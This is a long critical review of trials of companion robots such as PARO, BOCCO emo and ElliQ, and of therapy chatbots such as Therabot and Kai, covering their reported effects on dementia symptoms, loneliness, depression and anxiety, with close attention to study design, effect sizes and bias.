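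It is odd for a benefit to become clear only after the treatment has stopped. The sessions may have slowed a decline that took months to show. Or something else may have changed in a few of the ten units, which would be enough to produce the result in such a small trial. Even if the benefit is real, it may have come from the nurse and the other residents rather than the robot, because the comparison group had no equivalent gathering.

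Videos of the 30 residents in the seal groups give some support to that last possibility. Between week 2 and week 10, residents smiled and laughed at one another more and talked less with the seal on their laps. Jøranson and colleagues think the seal helped people to interact. They also noticed that residents with severe dementia had trouble staying focused on the seal, a drawback for a product whose appeal is that it demands so little.

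### One session a week or three

Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, tested the seal in six Japanese group homes, which are small residences for people with dementia. Staff put one seal for every four or five participants on a table in the common room for an hour and invited people to play. They then stepped in only to help someone reach a seal or to stop one person from monopolising it. For a month, some homes did this once a week and the others three times a week.

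Both groups had the robot. The team did not include a group without it because they thought earlier studies had already supported its effectiveness. The trial can therefore show whether three sessions are better than one, but not whether either is better than none.

The analysis included 85 of the 92 people assigned, 53 in the once-weekly group and 32 in the three-session group. Care workers' burden, scored from 0 to 60, fell by 3.29 points more in the three-session group (confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26, p = 0.030). The severity of residents' symptoms, scored from 0 to 36, fell by 1.98 points more in that group, but the confidence interval included zero (−0.15 to 4.10, p = 0.068).

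The paper describes the second result as clinically meaningful and attributes its lack of statistical significance to low power. The pandemic stopped recruitment well short of the planned 147 people, which left the trial with a 59 per cent chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find. But low power means the true effect could be smaller than the estimate as well as larger, and significant results from small trials tend to be overestimates.

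Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain this result. The three-session group started with milder symptoms, averaging 5.4 against 8.5, so chance alone should have narrowed the gap, but it widened. A bigger worry is that a senior care worker scored both the symptoms and the burden, and all the staff knew how often the seal came out. With only six homes, a new staff member or a difficult month in one of them could also shift the averages. One author works at the institute that developed PARO.

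A home that already owns a robot seal might reasonably try using it more often, since Inoue and colleagues recorded no harm in either group, but the result is not a reason to buy one.

### An hour with the seal in hospital

A hospital trial used a stronger comparison by giving both groups company. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, studied patients with dementia, delirium (sudden confusion) or both. Forty-five patients had two one-hour visits with the seal, and 42 had the same amount of time with a research assistant.

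Agitation scores were almost identical at the start, at 9.3 and 9.4. Twenty minutes into the visit, they had fallen to 3.9 with the seal and 7.0 with the assistant (p = 0.004). The seal group's scores stayed lower for the rest of the hour, but the difference was no longer significant. Pain scores on the first day were lower with the seal at 20 minutes (1.64 against 2.28) and at 60 minutes (0.9 against 1.8). The benefits did not last through the second day.

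The title is accurate about those moments but leaves out how short they were. The evidence for less agitation covers about 20 minutes of a first visit, so a ward manager who read only the title might expect patients to stay calmer for longer than the trial showed. Twenty quiet minutes can still be useful and may be enough to change a dressing or take blood, though the trial did not test this. The result is also the best sign in any of these trials that the seal can calm people more than human company does, at least briefly.

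### The trials taken together

In *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon (2026) reviewed 34 randomised studies with 2,476 participants and could pool results from 20 of them. Positive numbers here favour the robot.

| Outcome | Trials pooled | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
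| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 | −1.57 to 2.62 |
| Social and communication skills | 5 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 | −1.66 to 2.56 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 |

Only the first average is statistically significant. Its prediction interval includes zero, so a new care home could see a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

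The review covers more than pet robots in dementia care. Only 14 of its 34 studies involved older people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment, and 11 used PARO. Thirteen involved children who were autistic or in hospital, and nearly half the studies used humanoid robots. The five trials of social skills all enrolled autistic children, and the average for stress and pain includes children undergoing needle procedures. A care home can ignore those two rows and look at the first two, whose trials all involved older people.

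Those two rows also overlap. All four agitation trials used PARO, and all four also appear in the first row, three of them with identical scores. The first row adds two trials of other robots. One tested Joy for All, a robotic pet, in care homes over four months and reported by far the largest effect of the six, 1.05. The average effect in the PARO trials alone is 0.32, which is not statistically significant. The review's one positive finding therefore depends a good deal on the trial of Joy for All, and buyers interested in pet robots might consider that product as well.

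Kim and Jeon left out each of the six trials in turn to test how far the positive result depended on any one of them. It stayed significant in only one of the six cases. In one of the trials, an American study of PARO, Petersen and colleagues concluded that anxiety fell, but their table appears to show anxiety and depression scores rising in the PARO group. The reviewers assumed that the figures meant improvement. Without that trial, the average falls slightly to 0.40 and is no longer significant (p = 0.095).

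The review rates the certainty of the evidence as low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for everything else, and concludes that the evidence does not support routine use. One passage wrongly attributes the Queensland questionnaire result and the Norwegian agitation result to other trials, so anyone quoting the review should check the originals. Most of the comparisons are with usual care, not with a soft toy.

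### The seal as an alternative to sedating drugs

Supporters of the seal can accept most of this and still argue that, when a resident is agitated, a home should try the seal before drugs without waiting for perfect evidence that it works. Moyle and colleagues point out that staff often turn first to psychotropic drugs, although these have known adverse effects and uncertain benefits. Antipsychotics, for example, raise the risk of death in people with dementia, whereas the worst reaction to the seal in the Queensland trial was a little anger.

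This is a good argument for trying something other than drugs first. To support the seal in particular, it needs evidence that residents who have the seal take fewer drugs, and there is little of that:

- The Petersen trial reported less need for psychotropic drugs and painkillers with the seal, as Inoue and colleagues note. This is the same trial whose anxiety and depression figures contradict its conclusion.
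- In Norway, medication was the first research question on the trial's registration. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a scoping review, reports lower use of psychotropic drugs among the participants with severe dementia. A result for part of a 60-person trial is a reason to run another trial, not to change prescribing.
- The Queensland team registered the use of as-needed psychotropic drugs as a secondary outcome. The main paper does not report it. The abstract of the cost analysis names medication among its aims but gives no result.
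- *The Effectiveness of Social Robots for Older Adults* (2019) mentions reduced medication in its narrative summary of 11 trials. Its pooled results, which covered agitation, anxiety and quality of life, were not significant.

None of the trials described here compared the seal with a drug. The people who respond to the seal also differ from those most likely to be sedated. The scoping review describes an analysis of ten weeks of seal sessions in which residents with less agitation and milder cognitive impairment gained more. The analysis recommended using the seal only for people with low to moderate agitation. Doctors presumably prescribe sedatives mainly to people who are more agitated than that.

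The argument that a robotic seal is low-risk also applies to a soft toy, which costs much less. Both raise the question of whether it is right to let someone believe a toy is alive, and relatives often have to consent on the person's behalf. A home that wants to use fewer sedatives could start with a soft toy while a doctor reviews each prescription. If it then tries a robotic seal, it should count the doses given before and after, and ideally compare them with those in a similar unit without one, because residents may look calmer without taking less medication.

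## Whether robots and voice assistants reduce loneliness in older people

Care services also offer robotic pets, talking robots and voice assistants to lonely older people, many of whom have no memory problems. Few good trials have tested this use. Murayama and Takase, who ran a randomised trial of the BOCCO emo tabletop robot in Tokyo, count only three earlier randomised trials that measured loneliness in care facilities. One tested a robot dog, one the PARO robotic seal and one the humanoid robot Pepper.

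### Three small trials in care homes

Banks and colleagues (2008) studied residents of American nursing homes who had visits from the robotic dog AIBO, visits from a living dog, or no visits for eight weeks. Loneliness fell significantly in both groups that had visits, compared with the group that had none, and the reduction was about the same with either dog.

This result is weak evidence that a robot could replace a living dog in homes that can't keep an animal, because only 13 people had AIBO. With 13 people in each group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. The living dog could have been a good deal better, and the trial would probably have missed it. Residents without visits also missed the company of the person who brought the dog, living or robotic, which may explain part of any difference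 between them and the residents who were visited.

In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, Robinson and colleagues tested PARO, a robot seal, with 40 residents of a home in New Zealand. Half had sessions with the seal over 12 weeks and half carried on with their normal activities. Loneliness fell more in the seal group, but this group started out much lonelier, so regression to the mean explains part of the difference. The researchers also observed residents around the seal and around a dog that lived at the home. Residents talked to and touched the seal more than the dog, and more of them joined in conversations about the seal. The researchers suggest that the seal may meet needs that a resident animal does not, but novelty could explain the difference just as well, because everybody already knew the dog.

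Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022) tested the robot Pepper for two weeks in care homes in England and Japan. Some residents had a version that adapted its conversation to their cultural background, some had a more limited version, and some had ordinary care. Loneliness fell slightly among residents who had Pepper, but not significantly more than among those who had ordinary care. Only 33 people completed the trial, and two weeks is a short time for loneliness to change, so the trial doesn't show whether Pepper reduces loneliness.

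These trials had little more than a hundred participants in total, yet they have supported some confident advice. Yen and colleagues, in *The effect of social robots on depression and loneliness* (2024), reviewed eight randomised trials in long-term care, found large effects on both outcomes, and recommend robots as part of daily care. If Murayama and Takase's count is right, the loneliness evidence behind that recommendation comes mainly from trials of AIBO, PARO and Pepper. Kim and Jeon's more recent and much larger review, of 34 randomised studies, did not pool results for loneliness.

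### A talking robot for people living alone

Murayama and Takase's own trial is the best evidence on older people who live alone. They recruited through community centres, local events and welfare organisations, using flyers that invited people to chat with a robot every day and did not emphasise loneliness. Of the 76 people who volunteered, three were not lonely enough to take part. A computer assigned 36 of the others to the robot and 37 to no service. Five people dropped out, leaving 34 in each group. The average age of those who remained was 82, and 64 of the 68 were women.

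People in the robot group had BOCCO emo at home for four weeks. They exchanged messages with it 5.5 times a day on average, though some did so only once a day and one person did so 18 times. The comparison group could borrow the robot after the trial.

| Outcome (range of scores) | Robot group, before and after | No service, before and after | Difference in change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
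| Loneliness, UCLA scale (20 to 80) | 41.2, 37.4 | 39.3, 38.9 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
| Psychological wellbeing (0 to 25, higher is better) | 14.5, 16.6 | 14.6, 14.9 | 1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Depression (0 to 24) | 16.6, 14.6 | 16.6, 15.9 | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.7) |
| Contacts with family and friends per month | 36.6, 36.8 | 37.3, 37.4 | 0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more with the robot than without it. The starting scores had a standard deviation of 9.8 in the robot group and 12.4 in the comparison group, which combine to

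√((9.8² + 12.4²) ÷ 2) = 11.2

so the effect size is −3.1 ÷ 11.2 = −0.28, which is small, with a confidence interval from about −0.53 to −0.04.

Some reviewers divide by the standard deviation of people's *changes* instead. In this trial the changes varied much less than the scores did (standard deviations of 6.3 and 4.7, or 5.6 combined), so the same 3.1 points give an effect size of −0.56, which is medium rather than small. To interpret an effect size in a brochure, buyers need to know which standard deviation the seller used.

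The effect was also less than half the 7-point difference the team had planned the trial around, which they took from Robinson's seal trial. Murayama and Takase suggest that Japanese people may express loneliness less openly than Westerners, and that life at home varies more than life in an institution. A simpler explanation is that the seal trial overestimated the benefit, because it was small and its groups' scores differed so much at the start. The Tokyo groups also differed at the start, by 1.9 points, but their scores were stable enough over the four weeks that correcting for this would change the result by only a few tenths of a point.

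Participants' expectations are a bigger worry, because everyone knew whether they had a robot and the comparison group got nothing. The security company SECOM, which helps to provide the service, paid for the trial, and its staff handed out the questionnaires when they installed and collected the robots. After a month with a free robot, participants may have given more favourable answers because the company's staff brought the form. But participants filled in the answers themselves, the researchers asked them to be honest, and the data analyst did not know who had been in which group. SECOM had no part in the design or analysis, though Murayama has received funding from it. These precautions help, but a true effect somewhat below 3 points seems more likely than one above it.

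The trial's larger limit is that human operators, not software, wrote what the robot said. One 90-year-old woman wrote that robots can feel mechanical to talk to, but that this one was more like talking with a person.

Murayama and Takase's trial is evidence only for a round-the-clock messaging service staffed by people and delivered through a friendly device. They argue that their findings probably apply to other social robots, because participants described experiences much like those in studies of fully automated ones, but similar comments don't imply a similar effect on loneliness. To learn what a language model would add or lose, researchers would have to give all participants the same robot and assign some to human replies and others to generated ones.

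Participants felt less lonely, but they did not see or phone their families and friends any more often (last row of the table).

Individual results also varied widely around the average. Murayama and Takase (2026), in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, studied 67 people from both groups during the month each had the robot. Changes in loneliness ranged from an 18-point fall to a 13-point rise. People who had less contact with others beforehand tended to improve more, by about 2 points for each step down a three-step scale of contact. This analysis had no comparison group and tested many characteristics at once, so it supports recruiting more isolated people into the next trial but does not yet justify using contact levels to decide who gets a robot.

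Two other recent studies tested robotic animals with older people. Psychiatric News' *Robotic pets may improve positive affect in community-dwelling older adults* describes a four-week trial with 50 older people and their caregivers, in which half of the older people got a robotic pet of their choice. It reports a benefit in positive mood, but people can be more cheerful without being less lonely. Baisch and Kolling (2026), in *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, studied 29 older adults with a robot dinosaur. Longer use appeared to go with lower acceptance, especially among lonely people. They wonder whether time with a machine makes people more aware of the company they lack. With 29 people that is only a possibility, but a service should at least ask lonely users after a couple of weeks whether they still want the robot.

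### Voice assistants and other talking programs

Evidence on voice assistants is weaker because the studies mostly measured people before and after use, without a comparison group. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 studies of talking technology for older people without cognitive impairment. Nine tested robots, and the other eight tested voice assistants, chatbots or animated characters on a screen. The review includes only systems that converse without a human operator, so a robot like BOCCO emo would not qualify.

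Ten of the 17 studies had usable loneliness scores. In those ten, loneliness fell by an average of 0.35 standard deviations from the start of the study to the end (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). On a UCLA loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10, that would be 3.5 points.

Satake and colleagues had planned to compare people who had the technology with people who did not, but too few studies allowed it. Only three of the 17 were randomised trials, only five or six had enough data on a comparison group, and the quality of those was limited. The team therefore measured the change within each group of users and left the comparison groups out. They acknowledge that the 0.35 may include regression to the mean and other changes that the technology did not cause. The few controlled trials in the review showed only small differences between groups.

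Another reason for caution is that half the studies had 18 or fewer people using the technology. No study had outcomes scored by someone who didn't know who had received the technology, and none used a validated measure of social isolation. Depression also fell, but by an average of only 1.3 points on a 15-point scale, less than the 1.95 points that Satake and colleagues cite as the smallest change the scale can reliably detect in one person.

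The search ended in November 2024, and only one of the 17 studies used a large language model. That study did not report the averages needed for pooling, so the pooled estimate of 0.35 comes entirely from systems that could not converse as current voice assistants can. Newer assistants might do better, but they might not if people valued the music and reminders rather than the conversation.

Amazon's Echo speaker, which runs Alexa, was the most common device in the review, with three studies. In one study of a voice assistant, participants who were lonelier at the start were more likely to greet the device as if it were a person, and those who greeted it became less lonely. The greeters would probably have improved more than the others even if treating Alexa as company had no effect, because lonelier people have more room to improve. No randomised trial described here compares an ordinary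 household voice assistant with another activity or with no intervention.

### Why the reviews reach different averages

A second, partly overlapping review reports a much larger benefit. In *Wired for companionship*, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) pooled 19 studies with 1,083 older people, including people with dementia. The studies covered robotic pets as well as voice assistants. They found an average effect of −0.59 and describe the evidence that robots reduce loneliness as robust.

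The two reviews' results are more similar than those averages suggest. Negative numbers in the table mean less loneliness. The conversational agent rows come from Satake and colleagues, and the social robot rows come from Mehrabi and Ghezelbash.

| Studies pooled | Number | Average change in loneliness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational agents, before and after | 10 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
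| Of these, talking robots | 4 | −0.48 | −0.94 to −0.02 |
| Of these, voice assistants, chatbots and on-screen characters | 6 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.17 |
| Social robots, no comparison group | 11 | −0.40 | −0.64 to −0.17 |
| Social robots, with a comparison group | 8 | −0.88 | −1.71 to −0.04 |

(The paper prints the last upper limit as 0.042, but it has probably lost a minus sign, since the result is statistically significant and the other limit is −1.71.)

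For studies without a comparison group, the two reviews' averages are close, at −0.35 and −0.40. The gap between the reviews comes from the eight controlled studies. Satake's team could not use most of these because they tested robots that don't talk or included people with cognitive impairment.

The larger effect in controlled studies is more likely due to their setting than their rigour. Seven of the eight took place in nursing homes, a dementia care centre or a hospital, while most of the uncontrolled studies took place in private homes or independent living. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash take the larger effect as a sign that rigorous testing brings out the true benefit, but a comparison group normally removes some of the apparent improvement. There are too few studies to separate the effect of study design from that of setting.

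The results of the controlled studies also vary widely. The estimated variance of their true effects is about 1.0, and the usual formula gives a prediction interval of roughly −3.5 to 1.7, which is too wide for a care home to plan around.

Two of the review's findings, that robots work best in hospitals and that they work better in Turkey than in the United States, come from one small trial. It compared 18 patients in a Turkish hospital who had a robotic cat with 18 who did not, and it was the only study in a hospital and the only one in Turkey. The similar finding for Japan comes from six nursing home residents with AIBO and no comparison group. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash discuss cultural attitudes that might explain these national differences, but six people provide very little evidence about Japan.

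The Egger test was clearly positive, a sign that studies may be missing because of publication bias. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash reply that the lopsided pattern of results is natural, because a robot is unlikely to make people much lonelier. That is a fair point, but the studies most likely to be missing are those in which the robot made no difference, and their absence would be enough to inflate the average. The quality scores don't remove this doubt, because the team dropped the checklist's items on blinding and on concealing who would be assigned to which group, which they considered impractical for robots. A study could therefore score well without protecting its results from the influence of participants' hopes.

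Both reviews support the conclusion that older people who agree to try these products usually report somewhat less loneliness a few weeks later, but it is uncertain how much of that is due to the product. The Tokyo trial's estimate of −0.28 seems a better guide to the effect of a talking robot at home than −0.59 or −0.88, even though people wrote the robot's replies in that trial.

### Dolls in South Korea and ElliQ in New York

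The largest programmes began without evidence from trials. In South Korea, local governments and welfare agencies give older people Hyodol, a talking doll that looks like a young child, chats, and reminds its owner to take medicines. Its users are often poor and live alone, so the results are relevant to the people a council most wants to help. But the results are hard to interpret. Welfare workers choose who gets a doll, and those people may also be getting more visits and phone calls because someone has noticed that they are struggling.

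The evidence on the Hyodol doll is quasi-experimental and concerns depression more than loneliness. In a study of low-income, isolated South Koreans, Lee and colleagues found fewer depressive symptoms after three months, but the improvement was no longer evident at six. In another study, of Korean Americans, participants called the doll a grandchild or companion. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) also describes changes with Hyodol that were not statistically significant. People clearly grow fond of the doll, but the evidence that it makes them less lonely is still weak, and agencies that have bought thousands of the dolls are not fully neutral judges of whether they work.

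ElliQ, a tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics, has a screen and a moving, lamp-like head, and it starts conversations without waiting for a command. New York's state office for the aging began giving it to older residents in 2022 and announced a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness the next year. That figure appears to be the share of users who said the robot helped. It can't be a fall in scores on a scale like the UCLA Loneliness Scale, where even a drop from 60 to the lowest possible score, 20, is a fall of only 67 per cent.

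That survey is a useful measure of satisfaction, but it has no comparison group. Case managers picked people they thought would benefit, and anyone who disliked the robot could decline it or give it back, which would leave mainly people who liked it to answer the survey. The agency had paid for the robots and the company was selling them, so both had an interest in a good result. ElliQ may still work, and a state that hands out robots in batches could test this quite cheaply by choosing at random who gets one first and measuring everyone's loneliness before the second batch arrives.

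### LOVOT with and without its liveliness

A trial in China seemed set to show whether a robot has to do anything to reduce loneliness, which the other studies leave open. It used LOVOT, a soft robot on wheels that follows people around and reacts to their voices. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025), the trial's registration, originally described three groups in long-term care. One would spend time with an active LOVOT, one with the same robot in a quiet mode, and one with no robot, five days a week for a month. Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being (RoSEW)*, another copy of the early record, gives a planned size of 60 people and describes the quiet mode, in which the robot would be mute and would purr or blink only when touched.

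By November 2025 the RoSELL registration had dropped the quiet robot. The planned comparison is now between a LOVOT that each person helps to personalise, a standard LOVOT, and usual care with a similar amount of attention. According to the protocol by Chang and colleagues, the trial would recruit 100 people for 16 sessions of 20 minutes over eight weeks, then follow them for another three months. It could show whether personalising a robot helps, and giving the usual-care group similar attention is an improvement on most trials here. But it can't show whether the robot's movement and sound matter, as the Queensland trial did for agitation by using a switched-off seal. The updated record gives a start date of May 2025, several months before the revision, so readers of the eventual paper will need to check when the researchers settled on their comparison. No results from either version appear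 to have been published, although the planned completion date was April 2026.

Temasek Foundation's *First-of-its-kind Singapore study shows AI social robots improve well-being across generations* describes a larger LOVOT study, in which 105 older people, slightly more than half of them with dementia, took part in a 12-week programme. Their quality of life and happiness improved. The announcement describes these changes as associated with the robot, but participants also did structured group activities, which might have cheered them up without it.

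### What human company achieves

A robot that reduces loneliness more than no intervention does may still be a poor buy if phone calls work better. Kahlon and colleagues' 2021 trial tested phone calls with 240 clients of a Texas charity that delivers meals to people at home. Sixteen callers aged 17 to 23, with brief training in listening and showing empathy, phoned half of the clients for four weeks, while the other half got no calls. They called daily for the first five days, after which people could choose fewer calls, down to two a week.

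Loneliness on the three-item UCLA form fell by 1.1 points more among people who got calls, an effect of about 0.48 standard deviations. Depression and anxiety also improved. But on the De Jong Gierveld scale, the effect on loneliness was only 0.17 and not significant. Thirteen people dropped out of the call group, compared with one in the other group. Participants also knew whether they were getting calls, just as those in Tokyo knew whether they had a robot.

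The larger effect for phone calls (0.48, against 0.28 for the robot) doesn't show that calls work better, because the Texans were younger on average, they answered a shorter questionnaire, and the margins of error overlap. But the two trials lasted equally long, and both compared their service with no service. The callers needed no device and little training, while BOCCO emo needed a robot in every home and operators at all hours. A council considering a robot should at least get a price for the phone calls.

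Help from people does not always reduce loneliness either. *The effectiveness of social support interventions on loneliness among older people* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 randomised trials with 1,809 participants. The programmes ranged from group counselling and telephone support to singing and visits from animals. The average effect on loneliness was −0.60 (confidence interval −1.00 to −0.20), but results varied widely between trials (I² of 93 per cent). The seven programmes that combined several kinds of support averaged −1.26, while the 12 that offered a single kind averaged −0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.55 to 0.12).

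Huang and colleagues' figures hardly support their recommendation to keep programmes to three months or less. They recommend this because only those programmes showed a significant benefit. But the average effect was −0.68 for programmes under three months and −0.66 for those lasting three to six, and the second result missed significance because it was less precise. Only programmes longer than six months did clearly worse, at −0.17.

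The overall effect of social support, −0.60, is almost identical to Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's −0.59 for robots, but all the social support trials were randomised, while 11 of the 19 robot studies had no comparison group. The effect of a single form of human support, −0.22, is also much closer to that of the Tokyo robot. None of these trials randomly assigned lonely people to a robot, a regular caller or neither, and only such a direct comparison can show whether a robot can match a caller.

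## Whether therapy chatbots relieve depression and anxiety

The largest trial of a therapy chatbot had more participants than any robot trial described so far, and it compared the chatbot with psychologist-led therapy. But many participants in chatbot trials are students or other volunteers who signed up online, often with mild symptoms. A health service considering a chatbot for patients waiting for therapy has to judge how well the results apply to people with more severe symptoms.

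### What happens in a session

A session often starts when the person opens the app or gets a reminder from it, and the chatbot asks how they feel. A scripted chatbot such as Woebot uses the answer to select its next piece of prewritten text. The text might explain how staying at home worsens a low mood, help the person question a gloomy thought, or suggest planning something enjoyable. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a narrative review, calls these methods psychoeducation, cognitive restructuring and behavioural activation, which are all standard parts of cognitive behavioural therapy.

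Therabot generates its replies rather than following a script. Each time the person writes, the software sends its language model a prompt, the conversation so far, and the new message. Therabot's developers trained the model on mental health dialogues selected by experts. If someone says they feel nervous and overwhelmed, Therabot might suggest taking a step back and asking why. If a message suggests suicidal thoughts, the app shows a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

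Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage and combines generated conversation with structured exercises. New users answer questions about their difficulties and preferences, which Kai uses to make a plan. It sends a morning message to help them prepare for the day and an evening message to ask how it went, and they can write to it at any other time. Kai stores earlier conversations so users don't have to explain their situation again.

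ChatMind offers separate sessions of about 10 or 30 minutes, by voice or text. It asks what the problem is and what the person hopes for, then helps them find one small step that would improve things. This approach, called solution-focused therapy, spends little time on the causes of the problem.

### Therabot against a waitlist

In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) gave 70 people aged 18 to 28 either the chatbot Woebot or a self-help e-book for two weeks. Depression fell more with Woebot, by about 0.44 standard deviations, but anxiety did not fall more than with the e-book.

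The best-known trial of a generative chatbot, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025), came eight years later. It recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks and 104 to a waitlist. Participants had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems.

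Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 per cent among people who used the chatbot, Therabot. People on the waitlist improved too, but less. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal of the trial, PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen after four weeks by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waitlist, a difference of 3.5. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points, a difference of 3.7.

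If a fall of 7.9 points is 51 per cent, the average starting score was about 15.5. Assuming the waitlist group started at the same level, its scores fell by 27 per cent without a chatbot. Slightly more than half of the 51 per cent improvement would therefore probably have happened anyway, and Therabot accounts for the other 24 percentage points or so.

The remaining benefit is worth having. By Bauer-Staeb and colleagues' thresholds, someone who starts at 15 or 16 on the PHQ-9 needs to drop about 5 or 6 points to have an even chance of feeling better. The average Therabot user's score fell that much within four weeks, while the average score on the waitlist had not done so after eight. The estimate is imprecise, though. With 142 depressed participants split about evenly between the two groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the four-week difference runs from roughly 1.5 to 5.5 points.

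Anxiety also improved more with Therabot, by 0.84 standard deviations at four weeks (confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.79 at eight. Worries about weight improved more too, by 0.82 at four weeks and 0.63 at eight. These effects are large by convention, but they come from even smaller groups of 116 people with anxiety and 89 at risk of an eating disorder.

Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, says the results are comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". No one in the trial was assigned to a therapist, so he is comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies. Psychotherapy also looks very effective against a waitlist, with an average effect on depression of 0.95 in the trials that Cuijpers and colleagues analysed. Therabot may be nearly as good as a therapist, but showing that would take a trial that assigns people to one or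 the other.

Staff also read Therabot's replies after they were sent and stepped in 28 times to address a safety concern or correct an inappropriate reply. The results therefore apply to a chatbot monitored by a clinical team, as the trial did not test the software alone.

### Kai against group therapy and a waitlist

The Kai trial did compare a chatbot with human treatment. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai (336 students), weekly group therapy (331) or a waitlist (328). Anxiety on the GAD-7 fell by 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy (confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67), and by 2.15 points more than on the waitlist (1.65 to 2.65).

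Those two figures are almost the same, so group therapy did no better than waiting. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why, because it gives the scores for each group. It reports on 977 students from the same trial as the first paper. Both papers have the same registration number, the same three groups and nearly identical results, although each group in the second paper is four to seven students smaller.

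The 977 students are almost certainly the same group minus 18 people, although the paper presents them as everyone the team randomised. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of trials with students, also treats the two Kai reports as one study. Adding the two samples together to get nearly 2,000 participants would count the same people twice.

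| Average score, start and 12 weeks | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, GAD-7 (0 to 21) | 7.2, 6.3 | 7.5, 8.7 | 7.5, 8.7 |
| Depression, PHQ-9 (0 to 27) | 7.6, 6.7 | 8.2, 7.9 | 7.9, 8.9 |
| Trauma symptoms, short PCL-5 (0 to 16) | 4.3, 3.5 | 4.4, 3.8 | 4.6, 4.0 |
| Wellbeing, WHO-5 (0 to 100, higher is better) | 54.9, 61.4 | 52.4, 53.1 | 53.0, 50.4 |

Anxiety fell slightly, by 0.9 points, among students who used Kai and rose by 1.2 points in the other two groups, so the rise accounts for more than half of the difference between them. Kai may have protected students from whatever was making the others more anxious, which would be a real benefit. Shoshani points out that the trial took place during a long period of national stress. In calmer times, the waitlist group might not have become more anxious, and the difference could have been smaller.

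The group therapy did no better than the waitlist, so it was a weak comparison for the chatbot. Each therapy group had about 20 members, so an equal share of the 90 minutes would have given each student four and a half minutes to talk. Students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions, so poor attendance does not explain the result. About 91 per cent said the sessions were helpful, even though average anxiety in this group had risen as much as on the waitlist, which is a good reason not to accept a satisfaction survey as evidence that a product works.

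In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani suggests that a weekly group may not have been enough during such a stressful time, and advises against concluding that AI is better than therapy. That seems right, because the trial shows that Kai did better on anxiety than this group programme, but not that it would do better than a programme that relieves anxiety.

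Depression allows a fairer comparison of Kai with group therapy, which did work for this outcome. In the 977-student analysis, group therapy beat the waitlist by 1.25 points and Kai beat the waitlist by 1.91 (1.99 in the main paper). Kai's advantage over group therapy was 0.65 points (confidence interval 0.01 to 1.30), which was not significant after the team corrected for testing several outcomes. The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats students as independent, although those in the same therapy group share a psychologist and affect one another.

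The average improvement with Kai was also small, at 0.9 points on each scale, which is below any of the thresholds for noticing a change. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the trial, told The Washington Times (2026) it was not clear whether the students felt less depressed or anxious. Still, most students started with mild symptoms and had little room to improve. Among those who started at 10 or above on the GAD-7, 57 per cent of Kai users were below 10 at the end, compared with 10 per cent in group therapy and 7 per cent on the waitlist. Much of the benefit may therefore have gone to the more anxious students.

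The waitlist figure is surprisingly low, because regression to the mean usually brings more people than that below a cut-off. On the trauma questionnaire, more than half of the waitlisted students who started above the cut-off fell below it.

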